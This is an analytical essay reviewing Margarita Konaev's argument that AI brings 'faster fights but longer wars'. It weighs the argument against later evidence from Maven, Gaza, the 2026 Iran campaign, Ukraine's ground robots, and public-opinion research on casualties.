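# Margarita Konaev's essay "With AI, We'll See Faster Fights, but Longer Wars"

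## What does the essay argue?

*With AI, We'll See Faster Fights, but Longer Wars* is an essay by the political scientist Margarita Konaev on what artificial intelligence will do to war in cities. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, published it on 29 October 2019. Konaev predicts that AI will speed up individual fights, because commanders will learn sooner where the enemy is and decide sooner what to do. She argues that AI may also make wars longer, because machines that protect and supply soldiers keep more of them alive, and a government that loses few soldiers comes under less pressure to stop fighting.

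The "fights" in the title are engagements, such as a single fight for a street or a building. A campaign is a connected series of operations, such as the taking of a city, and a war is the whole armed conflict until it ends politically. The title is consistent because an army can win engagements faster and faster in a war that goes on for years.

Konaev wrote the essay in response to a public call from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. In July 2019 its leaders were Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Work and Schmidt (2019) complained in *In Search of Ideas* that most talk about AI in war was "either too abstract or too narrowly technical". In their first prompt, they began by asking "How will artificial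 intelligence affect the character and/or the nature of war?", then asked how AI differs from earlier military technology and how it will affect rivalry between states short of war. Konaev mostly addresses the opening question. The commission promised that its staff would read every article in the series and that at least two authors would address the commissioners in person. Konaev was therefore writing for officials, and her essay is organised like a policy memo, with a claim, a review of current Pentagon projects and some advice.

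### Why cities

Konaev came to military AI from the study of urban warfare. As a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), she worked on military uses of AI and on Russian military innovation, according to CSET's profile *Margarita Konaev*. Her wider research covers armed conflict and fighting in cities in the Middle East, Russia and Eurasia. She takes a sober view of AI, treating it as an "enabler", a set of tools that help armies with particular problems, so she needs a particular problem to examine.

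Her reasons for choosing the city are clearer in *The Future of Urban Warfare in the Age of Megacities* (2019), a long study she had published seven months earlier with Ifri, a French international relations institute. Konaev reported that nearly half of the world's armed conflicts take place mainly in urban areas, and that fighting there uses up soldiers, money and time. In Mosul, between 3,000 and 5,000 Islamic State fighters held out for nine months against nearly 100,000 Iraqi troops and allied militiamen with American-led air support. In the first Chechen war, the Russians found that even five attackers to one defender was often too few, partly because they had to guard almost every building they took. She also cites a review of 17 urban operations between 1939 and 1995, which repeatedly found heavy infantry losses, many deaths from snipers, mine injuries, and great difficulty evacuating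 the wounded.

Information also runs short. Aircraft and satellites can show roofs and streets but not cellars, sewers or tunnels. When Colonel Ralph Baker took a US brigade to Baghdad, its cameras, electronic reconnaissance and patrols produced "almost no actionable intelligence", so he rebuilt his system around a network of Iraqi informants.

An army fighting in a city lacks information about the enemy and loses many soldiers, and AI may help with both problems. Urban warfare is therefore a good place to look for large effects from AI, but a weaker basis for conclusions about war in general.

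### From data to faster engagements

The first half of the argument rests on two military functions. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, or ISR, is the work of finding out where the enemy is and what is happening. Command and control means the people, procedures and systems by which commanders decide and direct their forces. AI improves both, Konaev argues, and the result is a higher tempo, which is the speed at which a force observes, decides and acts in combat. Her reasoning, set out as premises, runs like this:

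1. A city at war produces more data than analysts can process, and the data goes stale quickly.
2. AI can sort the data at machine speed.
3. AI can merge what comes from different sensors and units into one shared picture, and may in time suggest courses of action.
4. Commanders who share a current picture agree on a course of action sooner.
5. Engagements in cities, which are quick already, therefore become quicker.

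The support for these premises is uneven, as Konaev acknowledges. For the first, she cites the hours analysts spend going through drone footage and the speed at which conditions change in battle. When a building collapses, a street closes or a neighbourhood changes sides, a report from minutes ago is worthless. For the second, she cites Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied image recognition to intelligence footage and had already supported the campaign against the Islamic State. The third premise was mostly a hope in 2019. An Army war game had shown the need for a "real-time digital picture" of scattered forces, but the Air Force's project for planning operations in the air, in space, in cyberspace, at sea and on land from one centre was still a concept. Konaev treats software that recommends what to do next, much as a shop recommends a purchase, only as a possibility. Recommendations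 based on past behaviour may mislead in a setting as complex as a city, so she makes the gain depend on systems that can work from live analysis of the battlefield.

Konaev doesn't look closely enough at the step from better information to more speed. She also discusses drone swarms, including a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that envisions 250 air and ground robots working together to support a small unit. One benefit, she says, is that wider and longer surveillance gives commanders more time to react. A commander can use that time to strike earlier, or to check who is in the building and strike later with fewer mistakes. Konaev expects decisions to be both better and faster, and does not discuss what happens when a better decision takes longer.

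### From fewer deaths to longer wars

Two further functions carry the second half. Force protection covers the measures that keep one's own soldiers from being killed or wounded. Sustainment is the supply, repair, transport and medical support that keep a force fighting. Konaev's premises here are partly about machines and partly about politics:

1. Robots and automated vehicles take over dangerous tasks and part of the supply work.
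2. Fewer soldiers die, and those who remain are better supplied, so the force can endure a longer war.
3. Heavy military losses reduce public support for a war, so lighter losses lower the political cost of continuing it.
4. Leaders who pay a lower political cost have less reason to stop before they have won.
5. Wars therefore last longer.

Konaev draws her examples from US military plans. The Army was planning a successor to its Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, which had proved vulnerable to mines, roadside bombs and anti-tank rockets in Iraq. Robotic vehicles would accompany the new one as scouts and escorts, to deter ambushes and protect its flank. Driverless supply trucks would follow a crewed lead truck. The armed services were also working on partly automated resupply by air and ground, evacuation of the wounded, and software that predicts when a vehicle will break down. Konaev concedes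 that ground vehicles still had technical trouble navigating on their own.

She had good reason to. Three months earlier, Konaev and Bendett (2019) had described in *Russian AI-Enabled Combat* the problems of the Uran-9, a Russian ground robot (an uncrewed vehicle, usually steered remotely) about the size of a small tank. Russian officials admitted in 2018 that it had failed its first mission in near-urban combat in Syria. Its operator had trouble making out the battlefield from its sensor data. The defence ministry later said that it had solved the main problems, but the episode shows how much the first premise required of the technology at the time.

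A protected and well-fed force is able to keep fighting (premise 2), but continuing a war also requires the will to do so (premise 3). Konaev emphasizes will, which depends on casualty sensitivity, the degree to which military losses reduce support for the war. She writes that ending a war is ultimately a political decision, and that in democracies public opinion helps shape decisions about force. If voters stay favourable, or merely indifferent, leaders can fight on until victory, "whenever (or whatever) that may be".

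Her evidence for that link is an analogy with US drone strikes. For nearly two decades, the United States had used drones to kill suspected terrorists around the world. The evidence that the strikes worked was mixed, and they had killed civilians many times. Most Americans still supported them, and Konaev says this was because the strikes put no American lives at risk and seemed fairly cheap. She suggests that AI in urban warfare "could represent a continuation of this dynamic".

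The drone analogy fits the politics better than the fighting. A drone campaign can continue with almost no American troops in danger, but attacking, clearing and holding a city still takes large numbers of soldiers on the ground, according to the Ifri study. Robots might reduce losses in a place like Mosul and still leave them far above those of a drone campaign. How far losses must fall before the public stops minding is a question for research on casualties and public opinion. Konaev cites the general finding that high casualties tend to lower support, but does not discuss the size of the effect or its exceptions.

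Konaev applies her argument to autocracies as well as democracies. Autocrats also feel pressure at home, and she observes that the governments of Syria, Russia and Saudi Arabia had become less willing to send their own troops into direct combat where many were likely to die. In Syria, though, allied militias and private contractors did the heaviest ground fighting for Moscow, as Konaev and Bendett noted. Governments that want to keep their own casualties down therefore had cheaper means than robots before AI, and still have them.

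Premises 2 to 5 are not specific to AI. Better armour or faster medical evacuation would start the same chain of effects if they saved enough lives.

### Three distinctions

Konaev distinguishes continuing a war from starting one. Human rights advocates had already argued that autonomous weapons would make leaders readier to use force, since they would risk fewer of their own people. She objects that much less had been said about wars already under way. A leader who had no wish to start a war may still find, in its third year, that nothing at home compels him to end it.

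The second distinction comes from the commission's own question. The *character* of war is how people fight, and it changes with technology, politics and society. The *nature* of war, which most scholars think never changes, is violent, political, and full of friction and uncertainty. Most of the essay concerns character. Near the end, Konaev turns to writers who expect AI to change the nature of war as well. They argue that machines fighting machines will act too fast for people to decide anything, so war will cease to be "politics by other means", a phrase that goes back to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Konaev agrees that AI could separate politics from war, but she thinks it would do so by changing the relations between the soldiers who fight, the civilian leaders who decide, and the public that backs or censures them. She then says that war in the age of AI will remain a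 continuation of politics, which is somewhat at odds with her earlier statement. She probably means that leaders would still make political decisions about war, but the public would have less reason to hold them to account.

Third, AI makes "a difference in degree, not a difference in kind". Urban engagements are already fast, and urban fighting is already long and costly; AI pushes further in the same direction. (Konaev was less sure of this distinction in the Ifri study, where she accepted that the scale of a megacity, a city of more than ten million people, can become a difference in kind.) This makes the thesis hard to test. A long war fought with AI does not confirm it, because urban wars were long before AI. The right comparison is with the same war fought without AI and with more soldiers killed, which nobody can observe.

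### What Konaev asks of the Pentagon

Konaev asks the Department of Defense to check whether its training and tactics for cities allow it to use AI systems well and, most of all, to look at its AI projects together. One office buys software that sorts intelligence, another buys robotic trucks, and each purchase makes sense by itself. But she worries that the projects "could interact in unexpected ways" and make it harder to turn military operations into lasting political results. She does not advise protecting soldiers less.

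A year later, she helped to produce something close to that overview. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) assesses how the Pentagon's research programmes could affect seven military capabilities. These include speed and "endurance", which combines protection and sustainment and means the ability to withstand enemy action and harsh conditions for as long as the mission takes. In the essay, nearly the same quality prolongs wars, but the report treats it as an asset that helps readiness and work with allies, and says the Pentagon should consider these benefits when deciding where to invest. The report does not mention longer wars among the problems it lists under endurance, which are poor military data and the difficulty soldiers face in managing several robots while fighting.

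In the same assessment, Konaev and colleagues wrote that keeping up a faster tempo strains soldiers and raises the rate at which a force loses people and equipment. If so, the essay's first prediction works against its second, since the added deaths in faster fights would offset some of the lives that robots save. In the essay, Konaev told the Pentagon to look for this kind of interaction, but she did not mention this one.

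### What is not in the essay

The essay's largest omission is the enemy's role in prolonging a war. Wars can also drag on through attrition, in which each side tries to wear down the other's soldiers and equipment faster than they can be replaced, and through adaptation, in which an army changes its tactics, equipment or organisation during a war in response to its opponent. A countermeasure, such as a device that jams a drone's radio link, can cancel an expensive advantage within months. Konaev develops no argument from any of these, and when she mentions faster adaptation, she means adaptation by the commanders who have the AI. She argues that a war lasts because one side is able to keep fighting, but doesn't explain why the other side has not yet lost.

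Konaev's March 2019 Ifri study describes how the Islamic State fitted cheap commercial drones with explosives and at one point had 70 of them over Mosul within 24 hours, nearly halting the Iraqi offensive. It also describes how Hamas and the Islamic State dug tunnels to escape advanced surveillance. The study explains long urban battles by a narrowing gap in strength. Armies use technology to take people off the battlefield while armed groups use social media to bring people onto it, which makes the two sides more equal and can lead to "longer and more destructive battles". Her October essay instead attributes long wars to a public that has stopped feeling the losses. The two explanations are compatible, but Konaev never discusses them together. Her later writing on Ukraine deals with a war in which the first explanation is hard to ignore.

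The essay covers the technical weaknesses of AI in a single sentence near the end. An adversary can poison a system's training data. A system may also fail at tasks or in surroundings that its training did not cover, and its opaque workings make it unpredictable. Each of these weaknesses would either stop AI from turning data into faster decisions or, worse, lead it to deliver wrong decisions sooner. Other contributors to the same series discussed these weaknesses at much greater length. Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal of the RAND Corporation, whose essay RAND (2020) summarised in its account of the call, expected AI to produce "fog of war machines", automated planners of deception that would leave commanders knowing less.

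The title and one heading state that wars *will* last longer. Konaev is more cautious in the body, where she writes that AI is "likely to draw out urban campaigns", that some advances "may end up prolonging urban conflicts", and that investment in AI "could inadvertently" lengthen these wars. The cautious wording represents her argument more fairly. She doesn't estimate how much longer wars would last or give an example of a war that AI had already prolonged. She also switches between campaigns, conflicts and wars, although a longer siege need not mean a longer war.

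Konaev generalizes from urban warfare to war as a whole in one sentence. She reasons that many countries are investing in military AI and a growing share of conflicts takes place in cities, so "we are likely headed for faster fights but longer wars". Nearly all the projects she discusses are American, and so is the public whose patience she describes. She never considers how long a war would last if both armies had military AI, or if only the defender had it.

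## Has AI made fighting faster, and have faster fights ended wars sooner?

Armies find and strike targets faster than they did when Konaev wrote her essay, partly because of AI, but their wars have not ended quickly. Israel fought in Gaza for two years using software that proposed targets. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in one day in February 2026, and the two countries still had no peace agreement in December.

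### Which steps AI shortens

An attack takes five steps: soldiers collect images, signals and reports, identify a target in them, decide whether to attack it, assign a weapon, and strike. AI speeds up identification the most, because software can pick out the few minutes of drone video that an analyst should watch. It can also speed up the choice of weapon by ranking the aircraft or guns within reach. It does little to shorten the drone's flight to the area or the shell's flight to the target, and a commander who wants to think or ask a lawyer needs as long as before.

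A small example with invented numbers shows how far this goes:

| Step | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | 10 | 10 |
| Identify | 60 | 5 |
| Decide | 10 | 10 |
| Assign | 5 | 5 |
| Strike | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 35 |

Suppose that infantry need six weeks to clear a district, because soldiers still have to enter every building, and that they have to stop and wait for such a strike 20 times. The software saves 55 minutes per strike, or about 18 hours in total, which is less than 2 percent of the six weeks.

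A faster targeting cycle can let an army hit targets that it used to miss. A mortar crew that moves once an hour escapes a 90-minute cycle but not a 35-minute one. The district may therefore fall somewhat sooner, but faster targeting doesn't replace the work of bringing up a fresh battalion, holding a street afterwards or negotiating a surrender.

### What armies have measured

Project Maven, which in 2019 was mainly a tool for sorting drone footage, is now the largest American example. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industrial partner. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. The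 user selects it, compares the available aircraft or guns by distance, fuel and time to strike, gives the order, and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to do this with eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that analysts had spent 97 percent of their time assembling the data.

The shared picture of the battlefield that Konaev described, mostly a hope in 2019, therefore exists in some form, and demand for it is strong. Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Poland had also bought the system by the end of November, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

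The best-known measurement of Maven is of staffing rather than speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied the exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. About 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had employed more than 2,000. The small cell needed far less labour, but it was no faster than the old one, and it was firing at practice targets. The Army's often-quoted figure of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour was a goal.

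Other steps remain slow. In one of these exercises, the corps needed up to two hours to review and approve a sensitive target, even with new software, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. American planners still prepare daily air sorties on a decades-old 72-hour cycle. CSET argued in 2026 that AI could shorten the cycle, but much of the necessary data is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

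Ukraine's Delta system gives its forces a similar live map, fed by drones and other sensors. The Ukrainian military increasingly requires new drones to connect to such platforms, as CSIS researchers found in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. AI tools that extract intelligence from sound and text, such as intercepted Russian messages, replace 99 percent of the human labour in that task. This figure again measures labour, not how much sooner a shell lands. In early 2025, Russian military scholars judged their own forces to be one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in this kind of software.

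The clearest figure in minutes comes from Russia, though AI may have little to do with it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that the time from detection to impact fell from hours to a few minutes with Glaz/Groza, a pair of programs that connect drone crews with artillery. The drone operator puts a crosshair on a target and clicks once. Glaz sends the coordinates from the drone's telemetry to a tablet or laptop running Groza, which calculates the range and angles from stored firing tables. An officer passes these to the gun crew. When the first round lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim.

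In this sequence a human finds the target, and the remaining steps use telemetry, arithmetic and a data link. The old method was slow because soldiers worked out positions by hand and read them over the radio. CSIS relied on Russian military journals, official media and the Telegram channels of volunteer developers, so "hours to minutes" is better read as a rough description than as an average of timed strikes. The change is still large, and ordinary software seems to explain most of it. Russian drone units and batteries were using Glaz/Groza routinely by August 2025, three and a half years into the full-scale invasion. By then both armies were engaging targets much faster, but neither had been able to end the war.

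### Gaza

Gaza is the closest case to the one Konaev had in mind, with a technically advanced army fighting in a dense city against an enemy in tunnels. Israel used Gospel, a system that proposes buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. *AI on the Frontline*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, says the systems produced recommendations "at unprecedented scale" and raised concerns about bias and misidentification.

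Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in an interview before the 2023 war that his forces had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that with the help of AI they produced 100 a day in May 2021. That round of fighting lasted 11 days. A far larger war began on 7 October 2023, and the military said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. A truce in January 2025 collapsed in March, and the main fighting stopped only with the ceasefire in October 2025.

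Israel used the same kind of AI tool in Gaza in both wars, but the first lasted 11 days and the second two years. Israel's aims explain the difference much better than its software does. In 2021 it wanted to weaken Hamas and stop the rockets. After the attack of October 2023 it set out to destroy Hamas and recover the hostages, which it could not do from the air, however many targets it found.

The accuracy of the recommendations is disputed. The Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported in April 2024, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that Lavender had at one point marked up to 37,000 Palestinians. The officers said that the military knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man. The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it uses no AI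 system to identify militants, that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must check each target independently.

Casualty totals don't settle the dispute because they don't show why people were killed. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters, had counted more than 67,000 dead by the October 2025 ceasefire. Some may have died because the software picked the wrong person. Better identification would not have saved others, who died because commanders accepted civilian deaths to hit the intended target.

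### Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 2,000 within a week. Senior officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

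Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said on 11 March that AI could turn work that took hours, "and sometimes even days", into seconds. He added that humans would always decide what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he did not name the systems. By the time Cooper spoke, his forces had struck 5,500 targets, and President Trump reportedly said that there was "practically nothing left to target". The strikes continued, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later put the total at 13,000 in 38 days.

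It is hard to say how much of this tempo came from AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper more modestly called it nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, when the Americans had no Maven and a very large targeting staff. The target count also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how many targets planners listed before the war. The 38-day average was about 340 a day, a third of the first day's total, so peacetime preparation probably explains a good deal of that total.

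Cooper told the Senate that his forces had achieved their military objectives "in less than 40 days", according to the War Department, but the war did not end. The two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, and talks in Pakistan then failed. Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely and kept up a naval blockade, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). A memorandum in June was supposed to lead to a final deal, but fighting resumed in July. According to ABC News, talks were stalled at the end of November and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in the first weeks. On 4 December, Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. By then the US Navy had turned away at least 163 ships. The conflict had become a contest over a shipping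 lane, and finding targets faster does not make either government concede.

Stanley seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. He said in September that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars last, and he doubted that its supply chains could sustain a rate of 13,000 strikes in 38 days "over months, years". He said his office was "really good" at tactical uses of AI and now had to prepare for fights of 90, 120 and 180 days.

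Gaza and Iran show that very fast targeting can coexist with a long war, but not that AI made either war longer. With slower targeting, either might have lasted even longer, and in Iran the speed may well have shortened the heavy bombing. Iran is also a weak test of an argument about fighting in cities, because the United States fought from the air and at sea and didn't have to clear Tehran with infantry.

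### Has better information spared civilians?

Konaev expected AI to reduce military casualties, accidental attacks on friendly troops and harm to civilians, because a commander with a live picture of the city should make fewer mistakes. CSIS similarly judges that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

The worst known mistake of the Iran war was a strike on its first day that hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, most of them pupils. The intelligence was years out of date. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, reports what Pentagon investigators found. Analysts had once listed the site as military. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system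 with no link to the main military database. Some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

Another account puts more of the blame on people. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed what three sources had told CNN: officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in October, so AI's role remained unresolved, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) pointed out.

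In both accounts, the Americans already had the information they needed to spare the school. Merging data helps only if the data include the right information and someone takes the time to check old entries. Konaev expected decisions to become both better and faster, but at Minab a better decision would have taken longer.

We can't tell from one strike, however terrible, whether AI raises or lowers the rate of mistakes. We would need to compare civilian deaths per strike with and without AI, under similar rules and in similar places. Even if AI lowers the rate, more civilians could die if the army strikes more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI cuts mistaken strikes from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, but the army now strikes 1,000 targets instead of 200. It would make 10 mistakes instead of 4.

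Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is much closer to what Konaev hoped for. Software that compares every listed target with recent images might well have detected the football pitch, if officers were willing to hold a strike on a target it flagged as doubtful.

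## Do fewer casualties make wars last longer?

Fewer casualties can prolong a war by giving a government more time before its public turns against the fighting. Research on public opinion partly supports this, and the last years of the American war in Afghanistan fit the pattern. But other influences on public support can easily outweigh a moderate drop in casualties, and nobody has shown that robots or AI have prolonged a war in this way.

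Konaev's argument has three links: machines reduce losses, lower losses preserve support, and preserved support lengthens the war. The conclusion needs all three.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government will tolerate 6,000 casualties (soldiers killed or wounded) before it gives up. At 500 casualties a month, it gives up after 12 months. If robots take over enough dangerous work to cut casualties to 350 a month, it gives up after about 17 months.

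This result depends on what commanders do with the added safety. They may order attacks they would previously have thought too dangerous, and if losses climb back to 500 a month, the government again gives up after 12 months. The machines may also help the army win, and if it wins in month 8 because of them, the war is shorter than it would have been without them.

| Case | Casualties a month | How the war ends | Months | Total casualties |
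|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 500 | Government gives up | 12 | 6,000 |
| Machines, same tactics | 350 | Government gives up | 17 | 6,000 |
| Machines, riskier tactics | 500 | Government gives up | 12 | 6,000 |
| Machines bring victory | 350 | Army wins | 8 | 2,800 |

A longer war isn't always worse. Suppose victory takes 15 months with or without machines, but a government without them would give up in month 12 and lose. If machines help it hold out and win, most governments would gladly accept the extra three months. Konaev worries more about wars in which victory has no clear date or meaning.

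The example also treats the limit of 6,000 as fixed. A real public will probably tolerate more when it is defending its own country or thinks it is winning.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

The American projects that Konaev described don't yet provide evidence about the first link, because American troops have not fought a long battle in a city since her essay appeared. The Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle, the robotic escorts and the driverless supply trucks therefore have no record of saving soldiers in one. The US Army cancelled its first competition for the vehicle, the planned successor to the Bradley, in January 2020, less than three months after the essay. It later started again, and in 2023 it renamed the vehicle the XM30.

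Ukraine is a much better test. Small Russian attack drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles to deliver supplies or collect the wounded (Farrell, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). Ground robots increasingly do this work. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026, 25,143 in August and about 112,000 in the year to early September (*Robots at work*, 2026). The monthly count reached 31,398 in October. Around the town of Pokrovsk, robots were already bringing up to 90 percent of supplies to front-line positions in late 2025, according to a BBC report cited in the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*.

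Part of the growth may come from better reporting. The ministry began logging these missions in its Delta system only around the turn of the year, according to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026), and units earn points for each verified mission that they can exchange for equipment. In about five months, the number of units reporting missions rose from 117 to 230, according to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*. Monthly missions also nearly doubled, from 7,511 in January to 14,059 in May, so the average stayed at a little over 60 a month per reporting unit. Some of the new units had probably just received robots, while others may have already had them and only started reporting.

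The number of missions also doesn't show how many lives were saved. President Zelensky said in a speech that 22,000 missions in three months had saved lives more than 22,000 times, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*. That would be right only if every trip would otherwise have killed someone. If one trip in 50 would otherwise have led to a casualty, a rate invented here for illustration, the October missions would have prevented about 630 casualties. The figure would be lower if soldiers on foot would have made fewer trips and left the front line short of food and ammunition. The defence ministry is more careful than the president and writes of lives "potentially saved" in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026).

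Ukraine's General Staff says that robots have reduced casualties by up to 30 percent, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. This matches the cut in the example above, but it is a maximum, and outsiders can't check it because Ukraine publishes little about its own losses. It is easier to believe that robots reduce casualties than that they reduce them by this much. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander in chief, also says that robots already take people off the front line and reduce casualties, according to the Atlantic Council.

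AI has had a small part in this so far. As recently as December 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reported a long front-line drive under AI control that the manufacturer called the world's first. Ukraine's experience is therefore mostly evidence about remote-controlled machines, which fit Konaev's argument as well as AI-controlled ones do.

The enemy can remove some of this protection by destroying the robots. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that Russia now has to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The number is doubtful, because the General Staff's tally is only 3,213 since 2022. The effect on supply runs is still plausible, since someone has to carry the ammunition when the robots are gone.

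Commanders also appear to use robots to attack more. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated. The attacker loses only machines when such an assault fails, so a commander can order another. If a later attempt succeeds, though, infantry will usually have to move up and hold the ground, and they may then suffer some of the casualties that the robots had prevented.

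### How much do losses affect support?

John Mueller's *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) gives the classic estimate of how casualties affect public support for a war. During the Korean and Vietnam wars, American support fell by roughly 15 percentage points each time total American casualties rose tenfold. The first few hundred casualties therefore reduced support as much as many thousands did later.

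Under this rule, a 30 percent cut in casualties would leave support higher at any given date by 15 × log₁₀(500/350), or about 2.3 percentage points. That could still prolong a war by months, because support falls more and more slowly as casualties mount. But a failed offensive or a tax increase could easily reduce support by more than that. The rule is also rough, and it comes from two wars that the United States fought with conscripts.

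Konaev's analogy with American drone strikes will hold for city fighting only when machines can replace most of the infantry who clear and hold buildings. To bring a city battle's losses near those of a drone campaign, machines would have to cut them from 500 a month to perhaps 5, which by Mueller's rule makes a difference of 30 points in public support. A 30 percent cut makes less than a tenth of that difference. Experts cited by the Atlantic Council don't consider robots a realistic alternative to infantry today.

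Lin-Greenberg notes in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that some studies find the public cares more about a war's aims and the chance of winning than about casualties. If so, the public may turn against a war it expects to lose, even if casualties are few.

Konaev's explanation of why Americans liked drone strikes may not apply to other countries either. Alparone et al. (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, ran survey experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany. Telling people that drones reduce the danger to soldiers did not significantly change their support for drone strikes compared with traditional operations, but presenting the strikes as a moral question lowered support.

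Much of the other research on drones concerns starting or escalating a conflict, so it provides little evidence about how long people will support a war. Horowitz (2017) ran a survey experiment for the Washington think tank CNAS with 259 Americans recruited online. Half read about a drone and half about a crewed aircraft. They were asked about sending forces into a potentially hostile area, shooting down an adversary's forces, and escalating after the loss of an aircraft. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* reports that almost 70 percent of those surveyed were willing to send drones into contested territory. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, a book of similar experiments by Walsh and a co-author, found "important but nuanced" effects on Americans' support for using force.

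Lin-Greenberg's own research is about escalation. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis in which the fictional country of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed drone, and three that it was a plane whose crew of four had died. All three teams with the crewed plane recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. The drone teams preferred steps such as a diplomatic protest, a show of force or fighter escorts for later flights.

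Seven teams is a small sample, but if three of them had chosen strikes for unrelated reasons, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also describes a similar pair of real events. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

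The effect of this restraint on the length of a war is unclear, because a conflict that stays small is easier to settle but also easier to let continue.

### Would the enemy hold out or give in?

The most relevant statistical work on the third link is Scott Bennett and Allan Stam's *The Declining Advantages of Democracy* (1998), which studies wars between states since 1816. When democracies won, they tended to win quickly, but after about 18 months they became more likely to settle for a draw. This fits the idea that pressure at home builds up and eventually ends wars. It doesn't show that casualties create the pressure, and the wars that lasted 18 months may simply have been the ones against tougher enemies.

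Afghanistan is the best evidence for Konaev's argument. Nearly 500 American troops died there in 2010, but fewer than 30 a year from 2015 to 2020, and the United States stayed until 2021. The low losses probably made it easier for presidents to put off leaving. But robots had little to do with the fall in American deaths. Most American troops had gone home, and Afghan soldiers did most of the fighting and suffered most of the deaths.

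In *Blood and robots*, published a few weeks before Konaev's essay, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019) considers how the enemy responds when a government replaces soldiers with machines. He starts from the theory that enemies fight partly because they disagree about who would win and how much each side would sacrifice. Fighting reveals both, and once they agree on what more fighting would bring, they can make a deal. A government that fights with robots can show its strength but reveals little about its resolve, since it risks only machines. The weaker side may suspect that the government doesn't care very much, so it avoids open battle, hides among civilians and waits. Gartzke concludes that replacing soldiers with machines will make conflicts more frequent and less decisive, and that they will tend to drag on.

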